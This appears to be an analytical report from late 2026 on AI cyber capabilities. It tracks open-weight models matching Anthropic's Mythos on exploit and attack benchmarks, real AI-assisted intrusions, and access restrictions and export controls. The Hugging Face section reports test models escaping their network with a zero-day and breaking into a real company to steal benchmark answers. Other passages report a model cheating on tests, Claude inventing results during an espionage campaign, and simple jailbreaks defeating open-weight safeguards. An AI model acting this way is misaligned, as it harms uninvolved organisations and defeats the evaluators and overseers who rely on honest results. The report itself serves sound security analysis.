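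Open-source projects are far from clearing the flaws Anthropic has reported to them. The number of known patches for those flaws rose by 532 between 22 May and 2 November, or just over three a day. At that rate, the 4,458 reported flaws that Anthropic did not know to be patched would take nearly four years to clear, even if it stopped looking for more. Some of those reports will turn out to be false, and Anthropic will have missed some fixes, so the true backlog is smaller. By comparison, Mozilla, which has paid engineers working on its own code, fixed about 14 security bugs a day in April.

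Lindner was therefore right about the bottleneck, at least for software without a well-funded owner, but he was too quick to say that nothing had changed. A company could tolerate many old flaws when turning one into an attack took scarce skill and a lot of time. If a model can do it in an afternoon, the same flaws are more dangerous.

It is less clear whether undiscovered bugs are running low. Mozilla wrote in May that it had not yet run out of bugs to find in Firefox. Different searchers have sometimes found the same flaws, as one would expect if few remained. VulnCheck noted that some flaws had been patched before Anthropic reported them, and that AISLE had supplied a fix for one flaw in the OpenSSL cryptography library well before Anthropic's report. But searchers who use similar models on the same popular programs would often find the same bugs even if many harder ones remained.

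New code also adds bugs. Mozilla plans to have its system check each change to Firefox as it enters the code, which could catch many of these bugs before they reach users.

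## How soon other developers could match Mythos

Amodei forecast that open-source and Chinese developers would match Mythos within six to twelve months, meaning between mid-October 2026 and mid-April 2027. That period has not ended, but Chinese companies released several strong open-weight models between June and November, and testers have compared them with Anthropic's.

Jack Clark, another Anthropic founder and the company's head of public benefit, gave a looser estimate in the same week. He told a conference on 13 April that Mythos was "not a special model" and that other companies would soon have equally capable ones. According to Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026), he expected open-source models from China to have the same abilities within a year and a half, which means by mid-October 2027, six months after Amodei's latest date. The estimates are compatible, but Amodei's was riskier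 because it also set an earliest date, so a match in the summer of 2026 would have been too early for his forecast but not for Clark's.

### What counts as a match

A rival could match Mythos Preview at finding flaws, building exploits or carrying out a whole attack. Tests of earlier models show that models don't gain these abilities at the same time. Mythos Preview was only slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at finding flaws but much better at building exploits against working defences, so a developer that catches up on the first could still be far behind on the second.

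Completing a whole attack is different again, because a model may not need any difficult exploits to take over a badly protected network.

### GLM-5.2 and the claim of parity in June

In mid-June the Beijing company Z.ai (Zhipu AI) released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters. Sivesind (2026) wrote in *Alert*, on the trade site SecureWorld, that the model had "just matched Mythos on bug-finding", citing the Wall Street Journal and tests by the code-security firm Semgrep.

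Semgrep's test covered one type of bug, in which a website fails to check whether users are allowed to see the records they ask for. GLM-5.2 scored about 39%, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, scored 32–37%. The score, called F1, combines the share of real bugs that a model finds (recall, R) with the share of its reports that are correct (precision, P):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that found half the bugs and was right in a third of its reports would score 40%, so neither product did very well. Claude Code is also a different product from Mythos. The test supports the claim that, on one kind of bug, GLM-5.2 was about as good as a tool Anthropic already sold.

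Sivesind cautions that nobody had independently verified some of Z.ai's broader claims, partly because outsiders often lacked access to Mythos. The article still concludes that comparable offensive ability had become widely available within six weeks of Amodei's warning in May.

Government tests don't support that conclusion. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on tasks that each test one skill. On simulated networks it performed like Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Anthropic had released both models before Mythos Preview. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also found the model's overall cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of a set of difficult capture-the-flag tasks, compared with 65.6% for Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress towards an exploit, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos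 Preview 57.2%.

AISI also tested V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It was about level with Opus 4.5 on narrow tasks, but on The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, it did worse than the older and weaker Sonnet 4.5. Its main advantage was price. On tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts help only on tasks that V4-Pro can sometimes solve.

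### Kimi K3 in July

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested it together. On ExploitBench, neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 exploited any of the 41 flaws to run code of its own choosing, while the leading American models did so for 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports overall scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3, 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 76.2% for the American models.

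Those American models were by then well ahead of Mythos Preview, which had scored 57.2% in CAISI's test earlier that month. Kimi K3 was therefore closer to Mythos Preview than to those models, but it was still far behind, and its 32.2% came entirely from the early stages of exploitation.

Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 could not finish a single browser exploit, but it could sometimes take over the entire simulated company because the test environment has planted weaknesses and no defenders. Real organisations with poor security may face capable attackers well before open-weight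 models can defeat a modern browser.

The security firm Irregular found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 was much more reliable in long attacks than GLM-5.2, which had solved none of the challenges in the same suite. On a harder set called FrontierCyber, Kimi K3 made progress but had no verified successes.

Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, close to the 16 that Opus 4.6 had managed, which puts it about five months behind on that range. The gap in general ability was smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that Kimi K3 had reached a level on a general index that a public closed model had reached 95 days earlier.

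The Decoder suggests that distillation, training one model on another's outputs, could explain the difference. Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's answers would learn a lot about programming but little about exploits. This explanation is plausible but depends on Kratsios's accusation, which may be wrong.

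### What the lag implies

AISI estimates how far behind an open-weight model is by finding the closed model it most resembles and counting the months between their release dates. If the lag stays constant, adding it to 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, gives the date when an open-weight equivalent should appear:

| Basis for the lag | Lag | Implied date of a Mythos Preview equivalent |
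|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 on narrow tasks | 4 months | 7 August 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro on narrow tasks | 5 months | 7 September 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 on ranges | 7 months | 7 November 2026 |
| Open-weight models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | 7 October 2026 to 7 February 2027 |

The figures for narrow tasks suggest that Amodei was too cautious, while the figure for ranges puts the match early in his window. AISI was more confident in the narrow-task result because it has many more narrow tasks than ranges.

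The assumption of a constant lag is doubtful, however. AISI measured the lag against closed models released up to February, and warned that it could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. If open-weight developers had only followed the old trend, four to seven months behind, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview, which means between March and June 2027. Epoch AI's estimate has a wide margin of error, though.

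Companies can also change the lag deliberately. A Chinese developer might keep its best model private, delay publishing the weights, or remove hacking material from the training data. If distillation matters as much as The Decoder suspects, restricting access to models like Mythos should slow imitators, because they can't collect the models' answers for training. Progress could also depend on access to chips. In July, the White House accused Moonshot of using Nvidia chips that American export rules ban.

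### GLM-5.3 comes close on exploits

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, a week after the earliest date in the table. At first it gave the model only to trusted partners, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), but it later let anyone download it.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published by Anthropic on 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived", as the company had warned they would. They found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, describes the result as close to Mythos Preview, which is slightly short of a match. Anthropic had an interest in the finding because it supported the company's warning and reflected badly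 on a cheap competitor. But CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

On Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, GLM-5.3 scored 160 in October, above OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157) but below GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The five-point gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview is not trivial, because the best closed models had gained only six points in the six months after Mythos Preview, reaching 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

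*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI) counts back from October, although Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August. This makes its headline figure look worse for open-weight developers than AISI's July estimate of four to seven months. Counting from the model's release, as AISI does, gives a lag of four or five months. Z.ai had apparently kept pace through most of the April jump.

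*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) provides the most worrying evidence about GLM-5.3. The model was given access to Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published in its code but not yet shipped to users. For about $1,000 in computing costs, it built an attack that only required the victim to load a web page and could then read any file on their computer and steal saved passwords.

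The attack worked on all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October and took the model 12 to 48 hours to develop, according to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a Russian news report on the study. Each time, the model also had to escape the browser's sandbox, which it did using an unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October.

In one respect this was harder than Anthropic's Firefox 147 test in April, which left out the sandbox. But the published fixes gave GLM-5.3 a valuable head start, and it found only one sandbox escape that worked across the releases. A similar attempt on Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed. That same month, Anthropic described a Chrome attack by its unreleased research model, so the best closed models probably still had a considerable lead against the hardest targets.

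Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular also recorded some successes for GLM-5.3 in multistage attacks. The model broke its instructions in separate tests, so its scores should be interpreted with the same caution as those of the closed models that AISI had caught cheating.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and whole attacks

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. According to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model has the same base as Kimi K3 but received much more training.

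Moonshot said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data to avoid extending what freely available models could do. This had a modest effect on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, where Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of tasks and a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% and that DeepSeek's newer open-weight model, V4.1-Flash, solved 85.7%. If those figures are right, a developer can more than double a model's success at exploitation in about three months without building a new base model, even while trying to limit that ability.

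AISI then compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, on three new ranges. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first open-weight model to reach that level. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the details:

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: a small company network with antivirus and basic protections | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
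| Doing Life Advanced: a better-protected version, attacked from outside | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy: a secure network with no planted route | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Some of the objections to The Last Ones don't apply to the first two ranges. Every machine in Doing Life runs antivirus software, and in the advanced version the model has to find its own way in through a vulnerable website. But none of the three ranges has active defenders or penalises a model for setting off alarms.

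Ten attempts are too few to show that two models are equally good, because a model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Average progress is more helpful, and it was also close on Doing Life, where Kimi K3.1 Pro averaged 20 of 23 steps and Mythos 5 averaged 19.

Each successful Kimi run cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, a takeover would cost about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version.

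### Where the forecast stands in December 2026

Amodei's forecast has probably come true for whole attacks. AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 rather than Mythos Preview, but Anthropic rated Mythos 5 slightly higher than Mythos Preview, so a model level with Mythos 5 should be at least about as good as Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 211 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and about six and a half months after the lunch. This was near the start of Amodei's window and three days before the date implied by the seven-month lag. The lag estimates are rough, so the close match with that date is partly luck.

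It is less certain whether other developers will match Mythos Preview at building exploits in time. GLM-5.3 had nearly reached its level before the window opened. Moonshot's figures suggest that newer models have improved a lot since Kimi K3, but they come from a private test, and AISI's comparison did not cover exploit development. Developers have until mid-April 2027 to close the remaining gap. At the rate they progressed between June and October, it would be surprising if none of them did.

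Bug-finding is the hardest to judge. Mythos Preview's lead there was small from the start, so open-weight models may have caught up before October. If they did, Amodei's forecast was too slow for this meaning of "match". Semgrep's test can't confirm this because it covered only one type of bug.

Clark's estimate has held up too, with eleven months to spare on whole attacks.

The best closed models are now ahead of Mythos, so a developer could match it without catching up to them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every run it completed. Kimi K3.1 Pro failed all 12 times. AISI thinks open-weight models are likely to reach the abilities of today's best closed models during 2027.

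### Why open weights change the risk

A company that runs its own model can watch for suspicious requests, block them, ban the customer, and improve its filters when someone gets past them. If all of that fails, it can switch the model off. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these options permanently. People can copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it on private machines where nobody else sees their requests. A law against future releases would not affect the copies they already have.

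The remaining safeguards are the refusals a developer trains into the model, and these have been weak. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused during ten exploit-building tasks. It also refused none of the offensive cyber tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on the protected Claude models. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing in AISI's tests, even though AISI used it as Moonshot had released it.

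Running such a model is somewhat harder than downloading it. Sivesind writes that GLM-5.2 works on consumer-grade hardware, but its weights take up about 744 gigabytes in the compressed form CAISI used, which stores one byte per parameter. CAISI ran it on data-centre chips. Kimi K3 has nearly three trillion parameters and would need about four times as much memory. Most criminals would have to rent computers, but the $1,000 Firefox attack suggests that many could afford to.

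The same openness helps defenders. A company can search its own code with GLM-5.3 without sending that code to anyone or waiting for Anthropic's approval, and Z.ai released a bug-scanning service, OpenVuln, alongside the model. Organisations outside Project Glasswing thus gained abilities close to those of Mythos Preview, but so did attackers, at the same time. The head start Anthropic tried to give defenders therefore lasted roughly from April until anyone could download GLM-5.3, or until November if the measure is a complete attack on a network.

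## Attacks seen outside the laboratory

Amodei warned of more breaches and more ransomware attacks on schools, hospitals and banks. Ransomware is software that locks an organisation's data until the organisation pays. By November 2026 there was good evidence that spies and criminals were using AI in real break-ins, and that attackers were exploiting more flaws than in 2025. The evidence on ransomware is much weaker.

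### The espionage campaign of 2025

The first well-documented campaign predates Mythos. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations, and said the Chinese state sponsored the group. Over the next ten days, the company banned the group's accounts and warned affected organisations, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

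The group tried to break into roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means five, the attackers got into about one in six.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its human operator for two to ten minutes. These figures understate the human role because they measure effort, and the attack still depended on people to make the major decisions.

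Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, including login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its claims. They relied mostly on standard security tools that anyone can get, and wrote little advanced code of their own. The campaign is good evidence that AI can save skilled attackers a lot of labour, but weak evidence about its ability to build new exploits, which is the skill that set Mythos apart.

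### LeCun's objection

When the American senator Chris Murphy expressed concern about the campaign, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." Regulatory capture is when companies shape the rules to suit themselves. LeCun thought these people were using "dubious studies" to get open-source models "regulated out of existence", as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*.

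LeCun had some grounds for suspicion, since Anthropic would gain from limits on open models and its report named no victims who could confirm the story. But the attackers had used Claude, a closed model, and Anthropic had failed to stop them at first, which makes the case an odd choice for an argument against open models. LeCun had an interest of his own, since Meta published open models.

Amodei has denied the related charge that Anthropic's warnings are "safety theater", but his own denial is weak evidence. A better answer is Google's later report of attacks in which AI did even more of the work. Google isn't neutral either, because it sells security services, but it signed the July letter opposing restrictions on open-weight models, so it's hard to accuse it of the motive LeCun had in mind. LeCun's objection is a reason to be careful about which laws are based on such reports, but it doesn't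 show that the attacks were invented.

### Spies and criminals in 2026

In May 2026, Google announced the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. A criminal group had built it to get past the two-factor login of a popular administration tool, and planned to use it on many victims at once. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the attackers' mistakes probably disrupted the plan. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* adds that the company may have prevented the attack by discovering the exploit. The tool's developer has since issued a patch.

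Google inferred from the code, with "high confidence," that the group had used AI. SiliconANGLE calls this the first "confirmed" case, which is slightly too strong.

AI companies have better evidence about their own customers because they can read those customers' requests. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 of them (67.3%) had used AI to make malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). There is no earlier year to compare the number of bans with, and the number would rise if Anthropic looked harder for misuse.

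The damage is clearer in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026:

- **A spy linked to Russia** targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The same operator stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.
- **Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters**, a criminal group, stole data and threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. They took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. In another theft, they used one software company to reach the data of about 200 of its customers.
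- **Two Chinese undergraduates** ran an automated search that produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*.

The ShinyHunters cases are the closest to the harm Amodei described. The criminals extorted money by threatening to leak data rather than by locking it, but a leak could be just as bad for a hospital or a bank.

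Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers", but its examples only partly support this. Its attribution of the Russian-linked case fits public reports about Midnight Blizzard, an established espionage group, and ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts. The undergraduates and a lone hacktivist who targeted European political parties are better examples. But the students found only "possible" zero-days, and many possible flaws reported to the maintainers of curl have turned out not to be real.

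All the cyber cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Mythos or Fable, the filtered model of the same class. This supports a doubt some researchers raised in April, which Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*. They said they could not tell how much Mythos increased the danger, because cheaper models could already do much of what it did. Anthropic now thinks AI poses a greater risk by speeding up every stage of an attack than by producing new exploits. The company also stresses that it chose its most notable cases, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

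By November, Google had found a system on an exposed server, connected to several AI models, that turned newly released patches into attacks and launched them without human approval. Markovic (2026) wrote in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that Google had never seen this before. In the 2025 espionage campaign, a person had still approved that step. The operator had labelled the system a "pilot" and seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

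The FBI issued an alert on 13 November about ARTEX, a free tool that uses AI agents to test security. Attackers had been using it since at least August against organisations in finance, healthcare, government, energy and other sectors. The alert is the closest official match to Amodei's warning about hospitals and banks, though the list of sectors does not show how many attacks succeeded. Google found that such tools "trade stealth for velocity", which makes them easier to detect.

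### The break-in at Hugging Face

One of the year's most serious AI attacks was not carried out by a criminal. In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an AI agent that had carried out many thousands of actions over a weekend. The company reported the break-in to the police without knowing who was responsible.

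Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible for the breach. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger internal prototype on ExploitGym, the benchmark of known flaws, with its usual safeguards reduced. The models used a zero-day to get out of the test network, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

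The damage was modest for a break-in of this kind. The attacking models reached a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several of its credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI later discovered that the attacking models had also got into four accounts on other companies' services.

Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses AI to sort through warnings, flagged the intrusion. The company's staff then shut the intruder out, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing credentials. OpenAI's security team had separately noticed the unusual activity, but Hugging Face was already containing the attack when the two companies spoke. OpenAI has since deactivated the prototype.

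The models got into a real company that was watching for intruders, and the company caught them. AISI could not test this in its simulated networks, which had no defenders. The incident does not show that criminals could get in the same way, because OpenAI had switched off the filters that its customers face, and the models used a substantial amount of computing power just to reach the internet.

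After the attack, safeguards meant to slow attackers also slowed the victim's investigation. Hugging Face wanted AI to help it analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but the commercial models it tried refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead and finished in hours what would normally take days.

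### Counting the flaws that attackers use

Individual cases can't show whether attacks are becoming more common. The best public yearly count comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers. It counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers used it before a patch was public. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers used 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The yearly total had stayed between 60 and 100 for several years.

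On 30 September 2026, the team published figures for January to August in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). The table converts the totals that Markovic (2026) gives in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* into monthly averages:

| Flaws that attackers exploited | Average per month, 2025 | Average per month, January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
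| All | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Flaws already public (the remainder) | about 3 | about 7 |
| Those Google rates high-risk | 2.3 | 9.4 |

The overall rate rose by about two-thirds. Zero-days rose by more than a third, from 8 to 11 a month, though Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, calls the increase marginal. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 130, well above the 2023 record. That projection depends heavily on August, when attackers used 22. The other seven months averaged between nine and ten, only a little above the 2023 rate. A single month's count can also mislead, because one attack may combine three or more zero-days and Google counts each of them.

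Google attributes the overall rise to attackers' rapid use of serious flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days", as Greig (2026) reported in *Google*. Based on the rounded averages, flaws that were already public account for about four of the seven extra each month, and zero-days for about three. But the use of public flaws grew much faster, more than doubling. Google's analysts think attackers may find it easier to have AI study a patch than to search for a new flaw, which is what Anthropic's testers had feared in April.

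The high-risk figure is the most worrying because it quadrupled. Google uses that rating for flaws that attackers can exploit reliably and widely.

Exploitation is still rare, with attackers using only about 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Monthly disclosures more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. By late September, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had counted more than 67,000 new entries in the public catalogue. These totals measure how many flaws people find and report, so they also rise when defenders find more.

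The time from disclosure to attack was already shrinking before Anthropic announced Mythos. Charrier and colleagues saw this among Chinese-linked groups in 2025. Google reports that in February, two months before the announcement, an AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more were using it within seven. Mythos-class models may shorten the delay further.

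These series cannot confirm the warning about ransomware. Google linked nine of the 90 zero-days in 2025 to groups seeking money, and only two to attacks that ended in ransomware. Zero-day attacks could therefore double without adding much to ransomware. Testing Amodei's warning would require comparing how many schools, hospitals and banks ransomware hit, and how much it cost them, before and after April 2026. A rise would support the warning only if there were also some evidence that AI was involved.

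### What a rise would show

The increase in exploited flaws is evidence of a worse year, but it can't be attributed to models like Mythos. Google's 2026 figures start in January, and for most of the period only Anthropic's chosen partners had access to Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3, which nearly matched it at building exploits, appeared in mid-August, too late to explain much of that month's jump. Older models, criminals' own ingenuity and the doubling in disclosures are more likely causes.

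The counts could also be too low or too high. Attackers hide their work, and most routers and security appliances can't run the software that would detect them, so Charrier and colleagues think their count for such devices is too low. Past incidents also keep coming to light, so the August 2026 figure may still grow. But defenders were using AI to watch their networks more closely in the same months, and some of the rise may be attacks they would previously have missed.

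Attributing an attack to AI is even harder. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was. An AI company can investigate only its own customers, and nobody keeps records of what a criminal does with a downloaded model. Google learned about the fully automated system because its operator left a server exposed. The known cases therefore overrepresent careless attackers and people who used commercial models.

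For the same reasons, a period without an increase in attacks is weak evidence. If attacks had not increased by August, Anthropic could have said that withholding Mythos had worked, and its critics could have said that the danger had never existed. The period since November is a fairer test, because anyone with enough computing power can now run a model that matches Mythos 5 on simulated attacks. If real attacks increase over the next year, and investigators keep finding such models on the attackers' machines, the warning will have been right. If attacks do not increase, either Amodei overestimated the danger or defenders used their head start well. Records of failed attacks would help distinguish between these two explanations.

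Even a sharp rise in attacks might be temporary. Writing for Google in April, deSouza (2026) predicted in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* that AI would eventually make software harder to attack than ever, after a "critical window of risk". Amodei expects something similar, so a rise that lasted for years would be evidence against his optimism about a finite supply of bugs, but not against his warning.

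## Restricted access and who should control it

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview to give defenders time to search their software for flaws with a tool that attackers lacked. Once users had installed the fix for a flaw, attackers who later obtained an equally good model could not exploit that flaw.

The extra time helps only if access stays limited and defenders use that time to patch. If a criminal gets the model in April, defenders have no head start, and a flaw that a partner finds in April is still dangerous in the autumn if nobody has fixed it. Even when the restriction works, organisations outside the programme can't use the model on their own code, so they depend on others to find the flaws that affect them.

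### The breach in April

Access to Mythos may not have stayed limited for even a day. Schappert (2026), in the opinion piece *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, writes that a group on the chat service Discord got into Mythos on the day of its debut. One member had a connection to an outside vendor of Anthropic's. Schappert dates this to February, which doesn't fit the public debut on 7 April. Browne, writing on 24 April, mentions reports that week of unauthorised users. The Discord group allegedly had no malicious intent.

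Schappert describes access to the system, not theft of the model. That makes the breach less serious, because a company can lock out intruders but can't recall a stolen copy. Still, it suggests how hard the restriction was to enforce. Each organisation with access has employees and contractors who might misuse it or lose control of their accounts. If each organisation had a 1% chance of a leak in a given month, the chance of at least one leak that month would be about 40% with 50 organisations (1 − 0.99^50) and about 87% with 200. The 1% is only an illustration, but it shows how the risk of a leak grows as more organisations get access.

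On 2 June, Anthropic widened the programme anyway, because too few defenders had the model. It extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

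In the same announcement, Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If the number is 200,000, the programme had reached about one in a thousand of them. Anthropic could not vet that many individually by invitation, so it needed either a much larger vetting scheme or a version of the model that was safe to sell to anyone, and it eventually built both.

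### Fable 5 and the question of adequate safeguards

Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has fewer and goes only to users whom Anthropic has approved. The table shows how access changed during 2026:

| Date | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more, after security checks |
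| 9 June | Fable 5 | The public |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Project Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nobody outside Anthropic |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | US organisations with government approval |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | The public again |
| 21 August | Mythos 5, inside Claude Security | Business customers scanning their code |
| 6 October | Mythos 5.1 | Security professionals who apply and pass vetting |
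| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | The public |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Approved applicants in security and biomedical research |

The release of Fable 5 on 9 June was surprising given what Anthropic had recently said. On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos. On 2 June it repeated that it had not yet developed them. A week later, it announced that its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release".

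Anthropic says it had spent months improving its classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch for dangerous requests and answers. When they detect a request about hacking, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead of Fable 5. In the month before the launch, the company says, it doubled the number of people working on the problem by moving staff from other teams. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to look for attacks spread across many requests.

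Anthropic also accepted a less precise filter for Fable 5. On 2 June it had said that the challenge was to make safeguards both strong and precise, because the same request can come from an attacker or a defender. It set Fable 5's classifiers to block most cyber work, including requests that were probably harmless, and said they would intervene in fewer than 5% of sessions. This avoids having to tell attackers from defenders by refusing both, so the problem was still partly unsolved on 9 June.

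The evidence that the safeguards were strong comes mainly from tests Anthropic arranged. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none, but AISI made progress towards one in brief testing. Anthropic said that preventing such techniques completely was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch an attacker first. That standard is reasonable for a commercial product but lower than the one the May statement seemed to set.

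### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when, on the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

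A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). In *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), carried by Broadband Breakfast, the Associated Press called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict the most advanced models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order at the time.

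*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, gives the fullest public account of the order's terms. Formally, the order required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models to any foreign person. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it, citing a legal power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule against letting controlled items reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

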